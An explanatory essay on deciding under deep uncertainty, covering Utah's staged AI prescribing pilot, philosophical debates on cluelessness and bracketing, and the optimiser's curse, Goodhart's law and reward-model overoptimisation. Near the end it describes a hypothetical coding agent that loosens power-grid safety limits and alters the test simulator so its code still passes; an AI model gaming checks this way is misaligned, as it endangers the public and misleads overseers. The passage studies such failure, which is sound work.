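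A trigger also has no effect if people ignore it. AI companies already have triggers in their safety policies, but Mengesha points out that each policy mainly covers the company's own decisions and treats hazards separately. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified crises. Some might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. Companies have reason to resist this because a vague plan leaves them free to change their minds.

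Adaptive pathways are maps of such choices. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal and which other actions would still be available at that point. The insurance regulator might plan to return claims to human staff if errors rose. That would be impossible if insurers had already dismissed the staff, so the regulator could require them to keep enough trained people until the trial ends. Keeping these people would cost money in the benign future, but without them the staged release would be much harder to reverse than it looks.

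### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a staged trial of AI prescribing on October 5, 2026. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

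This is a sensible way to catch common mistakes that a doctor can recognise from the prescription. If the AI makes such a mistake with 1 patient in 50, there is an 87% chance that it will make at least one among the first 100 patients, when a physician can still stop it. The short list of treatments also limits the damage any single mistake can do.

Rare mistakes are much harder to catch. If the AI makes a dangerous choice for 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing one among the first 500 patients is only 39%. Even if the AI made no serious errors with those 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 600 people a year in a service with 100,000 patients. Weekly samples may not help much. If the service treated 1,000 patients a week and a physician checked 50 of them, a 1-in-1,000 error would appear in the sample about once every 20 weeks.

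The stages are based on patient numbers rather than time, so they could also miss delayed harm. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, and a popular service might reach its 500th patient before the first patients know whether their treatment has worked. If the list includes antibiotic creams, wider use could make bacteria more resistant over several years. No review of individual prescriptions would detect this, because each one might be reasonable on its own.

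If the physician reviews only the photographs and answers that the patient gave the AI, both the physician and the AI may miss a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention or a skin condition that the photographs don't show. Patients who no longer visit a doctor may also lose the chance that a doctor will notice an unrelated illness. To measure that loss, the state would have to compare them with similar patients who still see a doctor.

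The stages are also a poor test of systemic effects. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. If many states and companies adopted similar systems, doctors might lose practice at routine prescribing, or one faulty model might make the same mistake everywhere it was used. A trial with 500 patients is too small to show either effect. Also, if Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, much of the evidence would concern a system no longer in use.

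Utah could reduce some of these gaps cheaply. It could require review of every prescription for a minimum period, such as six months, before moving to weekly samples, and it could contact patients later to ask how they are. It could also restart full review whenever the company changes the model or a sample reveals a serious error.

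## When unknown long-run effects could reverse the ranking

Utah could learn more about how its pilot affects patients by contacting them later, but nobody will ever trace most of the pilot's effects. A patient who gets an acne prescription at home doesn't drive to a clinic that afternoon. Other drivers then arrive a few seconds earlier, and some may conceive a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly an effect of the pilot. Over centuries, such effects could be far larger than the benefit of treating the acne.

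### Lenman's objection and Greaves's reply

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this observation to argue against consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends on how good its consequences are. The MIT course handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the first steps of his argument. Many important actions affect who will be born, and many trivial ones do so indirectly. All of these actions have vast, unpredictable effects, far larger than the foreseeable ones. Chappell, in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, summarises the rest. If people have no idea what the long-term effects of their actions will be, they have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives them. But an adequate ethical theory has to guide people, so consequentialism is not adequate.

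Chappell replies that long-run effects would matter even if people could never predict them. This is a fair defence of consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Non-consequentialists face the difficulty too because, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness*, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

Greaves rejects two reasons for ignoring unforeseen long-run effects. The first is that effects fade like ripples on a pond, but the number of people whose identity an action affects grows with each generation. The second is that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. On average, their total will be about 80 units away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. An action with a foreseeable benefit of one unit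 will therefore turn out worse than doing nothing almost half the time.

Greaves replies that people have to choose by expected value because they cannot know how things will turn out. For example, helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Not helping her could just as plausibly do the same, so the two possibilities have equal probability and cancel out when comparing expected values. The small benefit to the old lady then decides the matter. Greaves calls this **simple cluelessness** and thinks it harmless.

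This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probability when their evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one in two if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the principle is false as a general rule, but argues that a restricted version must be true because people depend on it whenever they bet on an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. The two dictator stories are a good case for the restricted version because they differ only in which action comes first. The book example lacks this symmetry, since no way of dividing up the colours is more natural than another.

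### Reasons that do not cancel

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. In **complex cluelessness**, there are reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one action will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving a child also changes population size. The child may live for another 60 years and have children, and parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good for the world and that it would be bad, and either effect could be larger than the benefit to the child. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments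 to provide health care themselves.

The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Inconclusive arguments on both sides don't justify giving each view a probability of 50%.

Doubt about an effect's direction is also different from doubt about how long it lasts. Tarsney assumes that a surviving civilisation is better than none, and models how quickly other events would cancel the difference. With the bednets, nobody is sure whether the long-run effect is a gain or a loss.

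### When two options cannot be ranked

A Bayesian would tell the donor to settle on a best guess and maximise expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be right, but she explores an alternative in which the donor holds several probability distributions at once, because the evidence doesn't single out one.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a donor who can pay for bednets or for a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future people lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't.

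| Donation | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | −90 | 60 |
| Wishes | −99 | 51 |

The donor puts the chance of running out at 30% if she pays for wishes, which makes that option worth 6. Paying for nets could increase the population, so she puts the chance with nets anywhere from 30% to 80%. Nets are worth 15 if the chance is 30% and −60 if it is 80%, so they are the better choice only if it is below 36%.

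Under the **maximality rule**, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability distribution in the set. Each donation is better on some of these distributions, so both are permissible and neither ranks above the other. Greaves considers a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is best on every distribution, which would forbid both donations. An analyst using robust decision making could report the 36% threshold, but it helps only a donor who has reason to think the true chance is above or below it.

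When two options cannot be ranked, a small improvement to one may not settle the choice, as it would if they were equally good. If the wish were worth 2 units instead of 1, the wish donation would be worth 7, which is still within the nets' range of −60 to 15, so the two still could not be ranked. A little extra evidence for one option is therefore often not enough to justify choosing it.

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. The abstract of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* concludes that many of their rankings of causes seem to conflict with reasonable assumptions about choice under deep uncertainty.

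### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and one of Kollin's co-authors, goes further and argues that no action ranks above any other once someone counts its effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. He bases this on unawareness, meaning that people have not conceived of some possible outcomes and conceive of others too coarsely to value them. His argument has three premises.

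1. **Normative.** To justify preferring action A to action B by their total consequences, it isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. One must expect, in a broad sense, that an idealised version of oneself would give A the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but could add up every possible consequence of both actions.
2. **Conceptual.** Someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting their idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. They should not invent a precise expected value, and they should not always force themselves to make a best guess.
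3. **Empirical.** Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences.

The empirical premise rests partly on how unfamiliar the most important events would be. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI or a civilisation spread across many stars, so nobody could correct their intuitions about either. DiGiovanni also points to past reversals. A medieval altruist who cared about the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of promoting science. More recently, people who warned early about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found companies to build it.

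DiGiovanni doesn't recommend doing nothing, because its total consequences are also unknown and so it ranks no higher than anything else. He allows that people can still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion. He also accepts that there are some impartial reasons to give to a good charity, but claims that nobody can tell whether they outweigh the reasons against. He thinks there are positive grounds for expecting weighty unknown considerations on both sides, not just a bare possibility of unknown drawbacks.

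The argument is also much weaker for decisions with a limited aim. Someone who eats a sandwich cannot list everything that might go wrong, but they know roughly how sandwiches affect people and have evidence from billions of earlier sandwiches. DiGiovanni treats unawareness as a matter of degree and thinks it is too small to matter in such cases. A health department that judges an AI prescriber by its patients' health over the next ten years is much closer to this case than to the bednet donor's. The argument applies fully to a company that wants to build AI faster for the sake of all future generations.

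### Four replies

Some critics say that **unknown effects cancel**. If people don't know which way the effects they have missed would point, they should expect a net effect of zero, as in Greaves's dictator stories. DiGiovanni answers that the unknowns don't come in matching pairs. Discovering a new drawback of bednets should change someone's view of what else they may have missed, so the balance would not stay exactly at zero. A critic replied that people should then update in the direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence suggests several directions at once, and it is unclear how to combine them. That seems right about population growth, but it is less obvious for every pair of actions, as his conclusion requires.

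Another reply is that **best guesses beat chance**. Good forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance without working through every path to the outcome. If intuitions about total consequences are even slightly better than chance, that should be enough to rank two actions. DiGiovanni objects that forecasters learn from their results, whereas nobody has seen the total consequences of any action. The considerations that occur to people may also be a biased sample, so intuition could mislead. Even superforecasters underestimated AI progress over just a few years, which supports his caution.

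The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have suggested that **heuristics suffice**, meaning that people can choose well by following simple rules, without comparing expected values. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should believe that a given rule leads to better total consequences. "Save lives when it is cheap to do so" has an excellent record of saving lives in the near term. But to show that it also makes the whole future better, its defender would have to weigh the long-run effects that the rule was meant to make it unnecessary to weigh.

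*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply from August 2026, compares the worry to radical scepticism. People reasonably believe in the external world even though nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that it exists, and perhaps they can also go on believing that saving a child is better than not saving one. DiGiovanni answers similar objections by arguing that nobody perceives total consequences directly, so a belief about them can be no better than the weighing behind it. The comparison with scepticism is weakest on this point, because people can't test a belief about the next million years the way they test their beliefs about tables and chairs.

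### Bracketing

Many people feel that the donor should choose the nets anyway and ignore the effects whose direction she cannot judge. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a decision theory called **bracketing**. In their example, the nets are better for one child by 10 units, the wish is better for the other child by 1, and it is unclear which donation is better for future people. If the donor sets future people aside, the nets are the better choice.

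The donor can do this in two ways. In bottom-up bracketing, she compares the options for each person separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear, then picks the option that is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none. Both methods favour the nets, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose options A and B affect three people, and the chance of a drought could be anything from 0% to 100%.

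| Option | Weather | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drought | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A | No drought | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | Drought | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | No drought | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off with A. For each of the other two people, the better option depends on the chance of drought. Bottom-up bracketing leaves those two out and picks A, even though B gives a total of 20 and A gives 11 whatever the weather. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and picks B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method for this reason.

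Both methods can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three programmes give people today 1, 2 and 3 units. The first also gives future people 10 units, the second gives them either 100 or −100 with unknown probability, and the third gives them nothing. Between the first and the second, a bracketer ignores future people and picks the second. She picks the third over the second for the same reason. But between the third and the first, the effects on future people are known, so she picks the first by 11 to 3. If she would pay a little for each switch, she could end up where she started with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that when all three are available at once, she can treat them all as permissible. For a series of choices, they extend bracketing to whole plans to avoid such losses.

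They conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future, because the distant effects are usually the unclear ones. DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, has doubts about this. What bracketing recommends depends on how the effects are divided up. A donor could say that the nets clearly save lives and that everything else is unclear. She could also pick one possible future with an enormous number of happy people, say that the nets clearly make it slightly less likely, and call everything else unclear. These divisions favour different choices, so anyone who uses bracketing needs a reason to prefer one of them.

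### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited people to criticise DiGiovanni's argument. Its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August, and the competition attracted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another of Kollin's co-authors. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no winning essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges know the subject well, but their verdict is weaker evidence than their reasons because all three had already published work on the problem and DiGiovanni was defending his own argument.

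**Mixed actions.** In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) imagines a claim so obscure that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. One action saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the sure thing on every probability distribution. But suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the gambles. If the claim has probability p, this saves ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) lives on average, which is 50 whatever p is. The coin toss is therefore better than the sure thing on every distribution, so at least this preference is justified.

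Thornley generalises the result. If an action is not best on any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. He suggests choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one distribution, which in practice lets people act on their best guess.

The example is sound, but real actions that Thornley's rule excludes are hard to find. He proposed giving exactly $5 to the wish charity, since no amount of thought could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't make $5 worse than either amount, and Thornley conceded that his test fails. One can still ask directly whether an action could be the best one available, but that question is much harder to answer.

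Clifton also thought that being best on one distribution was very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. The coin toss is also odd because, once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the two gambles and no longer has any reason to prefer it to the sure thing.

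**Graded comparisons.** Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the maximality rule itself. If an action's expected value ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million, the rule doesn't rank it above doing nothing. But if slight evidence moves the bottom of the range just above zero, the rule ranks the action as strictly better. Vinding thinks justification should come in degrees. In one simple example, he divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. An option that ranges from −1 to 100 then scores 0.98 against one that ranges from −100 to 1, where 1 is full preference.

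The objection to maximality is a good one, but the midpoint formula also has problems. In the donation case, the value of the nets ranges from −60 to 15, with a midpoint of −22.5, and the wishes are worth 6, so the formula favours the wishes by 0.76. If the highest plausible chance of running out of resources were 40% instead of 80%, the value of the nets would range from 0 to 15, and the formula would favour the nets by 0.2. The donor may have no good reason to choose one upper limit over the other.

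DiGiovanni made this criticism in general terms. He sees no reason to think that the best case for an action is larger or smaller than the worst case, so even a degree of preference may be too vague to use. Clifton added that including the same background consequences in both options can reverse the midpoint ranking. Vinding replied that other graded rules may do better, and that these flaws may still be less serious than those of maximality.

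Vinding recommends betting on the best-supported strategies, such as research that improves people's estimates and building up money and skilled people for later use. DiGiovanni suspects that these strategies would also have large side effects, for example on which institutions become locked in.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), published under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends the version of bracketing that Kollin and colleagues rejected. On this view, the reasons for helping come from individual people. In the drought case, given what the agent believes, person 1 could object to B and neither of the others could object to A or B, so A is the right choice even though its total is lower. This approach also gives a principled way to divide up the effects, because each person's whole life counts as one unit.

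Bottom-up bracketing has a serious drawback, however. If the agent learned that there would be a drought, the effects on everyone would be clear and she would choose B, and she would also choose B if she learned that there would be no drought. Under bottom-up bracketing she picks A now, although she knows that she would switch to B whichever she learned.

One judge was persuaded to take the bottom-up method more seriously but doubted it would help anyone decide. Bednets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If those individual effects are clear, the donor has to include them, but she still may not know whether they add up to a gain. Actions also change who will exist, so it can be unclear who counts as the same person under both options.

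### Learning by acting

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry that didn't win a prize, uses simulations of agents that cannot rank their options to examine what people can learn after they choose. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and its code. Dan.pandori chose the line of argument from several the model proposed and reproduced the results.

In one simulation, agents chose between ten interventions of unknown value and a safe option worth zero, and saw noisy results of each intervention they tried. An agent that stuck to the safe option unless something else was clearly better never tried an intervention in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. An agent that picked at random among the options it could not rank earned about 670 units on average, compared with 661 for an ordinary Bayesian agent. In another simulation, the agents received no feedback,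 and a best guess did no better than a coin toss.

The most interesting model compares staying in a familiar domain with exploring an unfamiliar one. The familiar domain yields 1 unit per step. The unfamiliar one is favourable with probability p, and then yields 2 units per step. Otherwise it does 50 units of harm on the first step, after which the agent goes back to the familiar domain for good. Over T steps:

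- Staying yields T.
- Exploring yields 2T if the domain is favourable, and (T − 1) − 50 if it is harmful.

Exploring therefore has the higher expected value when p is greater than 51/(T + 51). With 10 steps left, p must exceed 0.84. The threshold falls to 0.34 with 100 steps left and to 0.09 with 500, because a longer future leaves more time to benefit from a favourable domain.

Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9. Over 500 steps, exploring is better at every value in that range, so it is preferred even under the maximality rule. A policy of exploring and then adapting can be better than a policy of staying put even when two single actions cannot be ranked.

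DiGiovanni replied that he had never told anyone to stick to the safe option. He granted that exploring is better over a long enough horizon, but pointed out that nobody knows how long the horizon is. In the example, exploring is better for every p in the range only if the horizon exceeds 289 steps. An agent who knows only that the horizon is between 50 and 500 steps therefore cannot rank the two policies. He also objected that becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that could reverse the ranking. In the model, a single step reveals everything the agent needs to know. If learning took much longer in reality, exploring would need a longer horizon to be the better policy.

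Dan.pandori answered that they disagree on the factual question of how much and how quickly people can learn about long-run effects. That is true, but the result also depends on how bad the harm can be. If exploring could do 500 units of harm instead of 50, p would have to be above 0.5 even over 500 steps. The model also assumes the agent can retreat after a bad start. If a harmful first step ended all later income, as lock-in might, p would have to be above 0.5 however long the horizon was. The model therefore supports trying things that people can stop, such as a small trial of AI prescribing, much better than it supports steps they cannot undo, for which it is a poor argument.

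## Why optimisation exploits what a model leaves out

Dan.pandori's simulated agents tried interventions and learned from the results. But people often use a model to score many options in advance and then adopt the highest-scoring one. Any process that searches this way, human or machine, is an optimiser. A wider search finds better options, but it also finds more of the model's mistakes, and an option whose score is too high is especially likely to be chosen.

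### Disappointment from selection alone

Suppose a hospital compares ten AI systems for reading scans. Each has a true gain of zero over the system the hospital already uses, and the hospital's estimate of each gain has a standard error of 1. The best-looking of the ten will appear to gain 1.5 on average. If the hospital compares 1,000 systems, that figure rises to 3.2. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest. A hospital that paid 1 to install the best-looking of the ten would expect a profit of about 0.5 but lose 1.

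*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proved that it is general. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof in two steps. First, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the latter estimate is right on average. Second, the truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

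The curse is weaker when the options differ in value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the hospital would pick the best one 73% of the time and overestimate its choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.85 if all three were worth the same. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.) A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

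The remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before the analysis. *SAGE* (2026), which applies this to choosing prompts for AI models, uses a standard formula:

corrected value = μ + b × (estimate − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average true value of options of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose μ is 0 and τ is 2. System A has an estimated gain of 4 with a standard error of 1, and system B has an estimated gain of 6 with a standard error of 3. The corrected values are 3.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so the hospital should choose A.

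If every estimate had the same standard error, the correction would shrink them all by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The hospital would be disappointed but would still have made the best choice available. The correction also requires values for μ and τ. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that results are sensitive to such assumptions, especially after selection. Meta, where they work, can estimate μ and τ from many past experiments, but nobody has a comparable record for the effects of AI policies over fifty years.

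### An objective that omits something

Random errors in the estimates lead mainly to disappointment, but an objective that leaves out something people care about can lead to harm, because the optimiser can improve its score by sacrificing what was left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically.

In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for a common resource, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The optimiser's objective is a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for everything people want, but it includes only some of the attributes.

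Their example is a system that recommends posts on a social network. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. The model caps the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100 to represent the limits on users' attention and screen space. Diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

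Suppose all four start at 5, and none can fall below zero. The proxy is 10 and true utility is 20. The optimiser maximises the proxy by reducing diversity and wellbeing to zero and raising revenue and engagement to 7.07 each, which keeps the sum of the four squares at 100. The proxy rises to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

An even split happens to be the best possible state here, so any change makes things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start instead from a network with plenty of diversity and wellbeing but little revenue. The table shows such a case, assuming the optimiser changes the attributes in pairs.

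| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for the first half of this process. A company that tested the system only up to the third row would see revenue, engagement and true utility all rise, and could not tell from the proxy that it should stop there.

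Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 1 that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy includes. The theorem requires that the proxy always rises with every attribute it includes and that every attribute uses some of the resource. The result need not be bad, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

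Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The optimiser will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this.

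For example, suppose the first extra unit of revenue takes one unit of the resource, each further unit takes twice as much as the last, and each unit of wellbeing given up frees one unit of the resource. Ten more units of revenue then require giving up 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units of wellbeing. The social network is less extreme because, under a cap on squares, a negative value uses up the resource just as a positive one does. The optimiser would therefore stop lowering wellbeing at zero even if it could fall further, and true utility would stay at 14.1.

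### When a proxy stops being useful

The recommender illustrates Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart proposed an early version, about monetary policy, in 1975. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The regressional variant is the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. In the causal variant, raising the measure has no effect on the goal because the two were correlated only through a common cause. In the adversarial variant, someone games the measure.

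The harm from optimising a measure depends largely on how common very large errors in the measure are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error and examines what happens as people accept only options with higher and higher scores. An option can score extremely high because it serves the true goal extremely well, because the error is extremely large, or through some of both. If very large errors are much more common than very good options, an extreme score almost always results from an error. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values are fairly common in it, and light-tailed if they are extremely rare, as in a bell curve.

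Suppose an optimiser searches plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first case, each plan's score has an error that follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. In the second, the scores are exact, except that a bug adds between 10 and 1,000 points to one plan in 10,000, whatever its true value. The table gives the average true value of the winning plan.

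| Plans searched | Bell-shaped errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | About 0 |

If a measure's errors are bell-shaped, searching more plans always helps, though less and less. If a bug causes rare but large errors, searching more plans helps at first. But among a million plans, about 100 have the bug, and the plan that scores highest is one of them, so it is no better than a plan picked at random. The measure with the bug also looks better in small tests, so a company that compared the two measures on 1,000 plans would choose the wrong one.

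El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-shaped errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the measure stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

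Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four kinds.

| Kind | What happens under extreme optimisation | An example of when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Goal heavy-tailed, errors light-tailed and independent of it |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Goal and errors both bell-shaped, with the goal varying more |
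| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Goal light-tailed, errors heavy-tailed and independent of it |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Errors heavy-tailed and largest where the goal is lowest |

The terms "weak" and "strong" are not standard. The plans with the bug are a weak case in this table because their value falls back only to the average. Under the definitions in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper, the same case would be strong because more optimisation does harm beyond a certain point.

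The last row matters most for consequence models. If the bug affected only plans with a true value of −10, a search of a million plans would select one of them. Omitted attributes can produce a similar pattern. The recommender's proxy differs from true utility because it omits diversity and wellbeing, and the optimiser raises its score by reducing both. The reassuring results for light-tailed errors often assume that errors are independent of the goal, which is false when the attributes share a resource.

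There is some evidence about the errors in real AI training. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two open reward models, and their scores looked light-tailed. Searching for text with unusually high scores produced small gains. This is mildly reassuring, but both reward models were old and small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the quality of the answer.

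Light tails in ordinary samples also don't guarantee good results under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective began to fall once training had moved a model too far from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Superficial features, such as a confident tone, can then largely determine the score.

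### When a capable optimiser does worse than a random one

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) examines when optimisation leads to catastrophe rather than just a lower score than hoped for. It considers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. Such an objective lets a developer reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also rewards any other route to a high score.

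They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, which they call the contemporary value, is the best result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the world or what people want. Such a policy leaves the world roughly as it is. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, which they call the primordial value, is the best result from fully optimising an objective that has nothing to do with human wishes. They expect this value to be far lower. A superintelligent robot with a random objective, for example, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

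One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It scores better when there are fewer power cuts and when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that made random changes would do little damage, because engineers would reject its code.

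The main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that an objective must contain if a fully capable optimiser is to stay above the threshold. In bits, the minimum is D/p. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most achievable outcome. D depends on the threshold, v, and on a number q, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

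D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

D is large when arbitrary outcomes are nearly always bad, because picking out a good one then takes more information. Dividing by p makes the total much larger. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to identify many good ones. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the objective has to identify about a million good ones.

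Suppose the best possible value is 1, v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices. If the objective contains less information than this minimum, the optimiser falls below the threshold and so does worse than the best uninformed policy.

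The other half of the result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information the designer can provide, some objective containing no more than that information does better than the best uninformed policy when pursued with limited optimisation pressure. In the model, limiting the pressure means keeping the AI's behaviour close to that of uninformed policies. The theorem assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that even a weak hint about which to prefer is useful. It doesn't guarantee that every objective has a safe level of pressure, and it gives no method for finding that level for a particular objective.

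The first theorem relies on stronger assumptions. It assumes that whether an outcome is achievable is unrelated to whether it is good, and that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this need not help, since if one outcome in a group is unachievable, the others may be too. That is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for broad ones. If "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" were a single group that a capable agent could nearly always achieve, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4.

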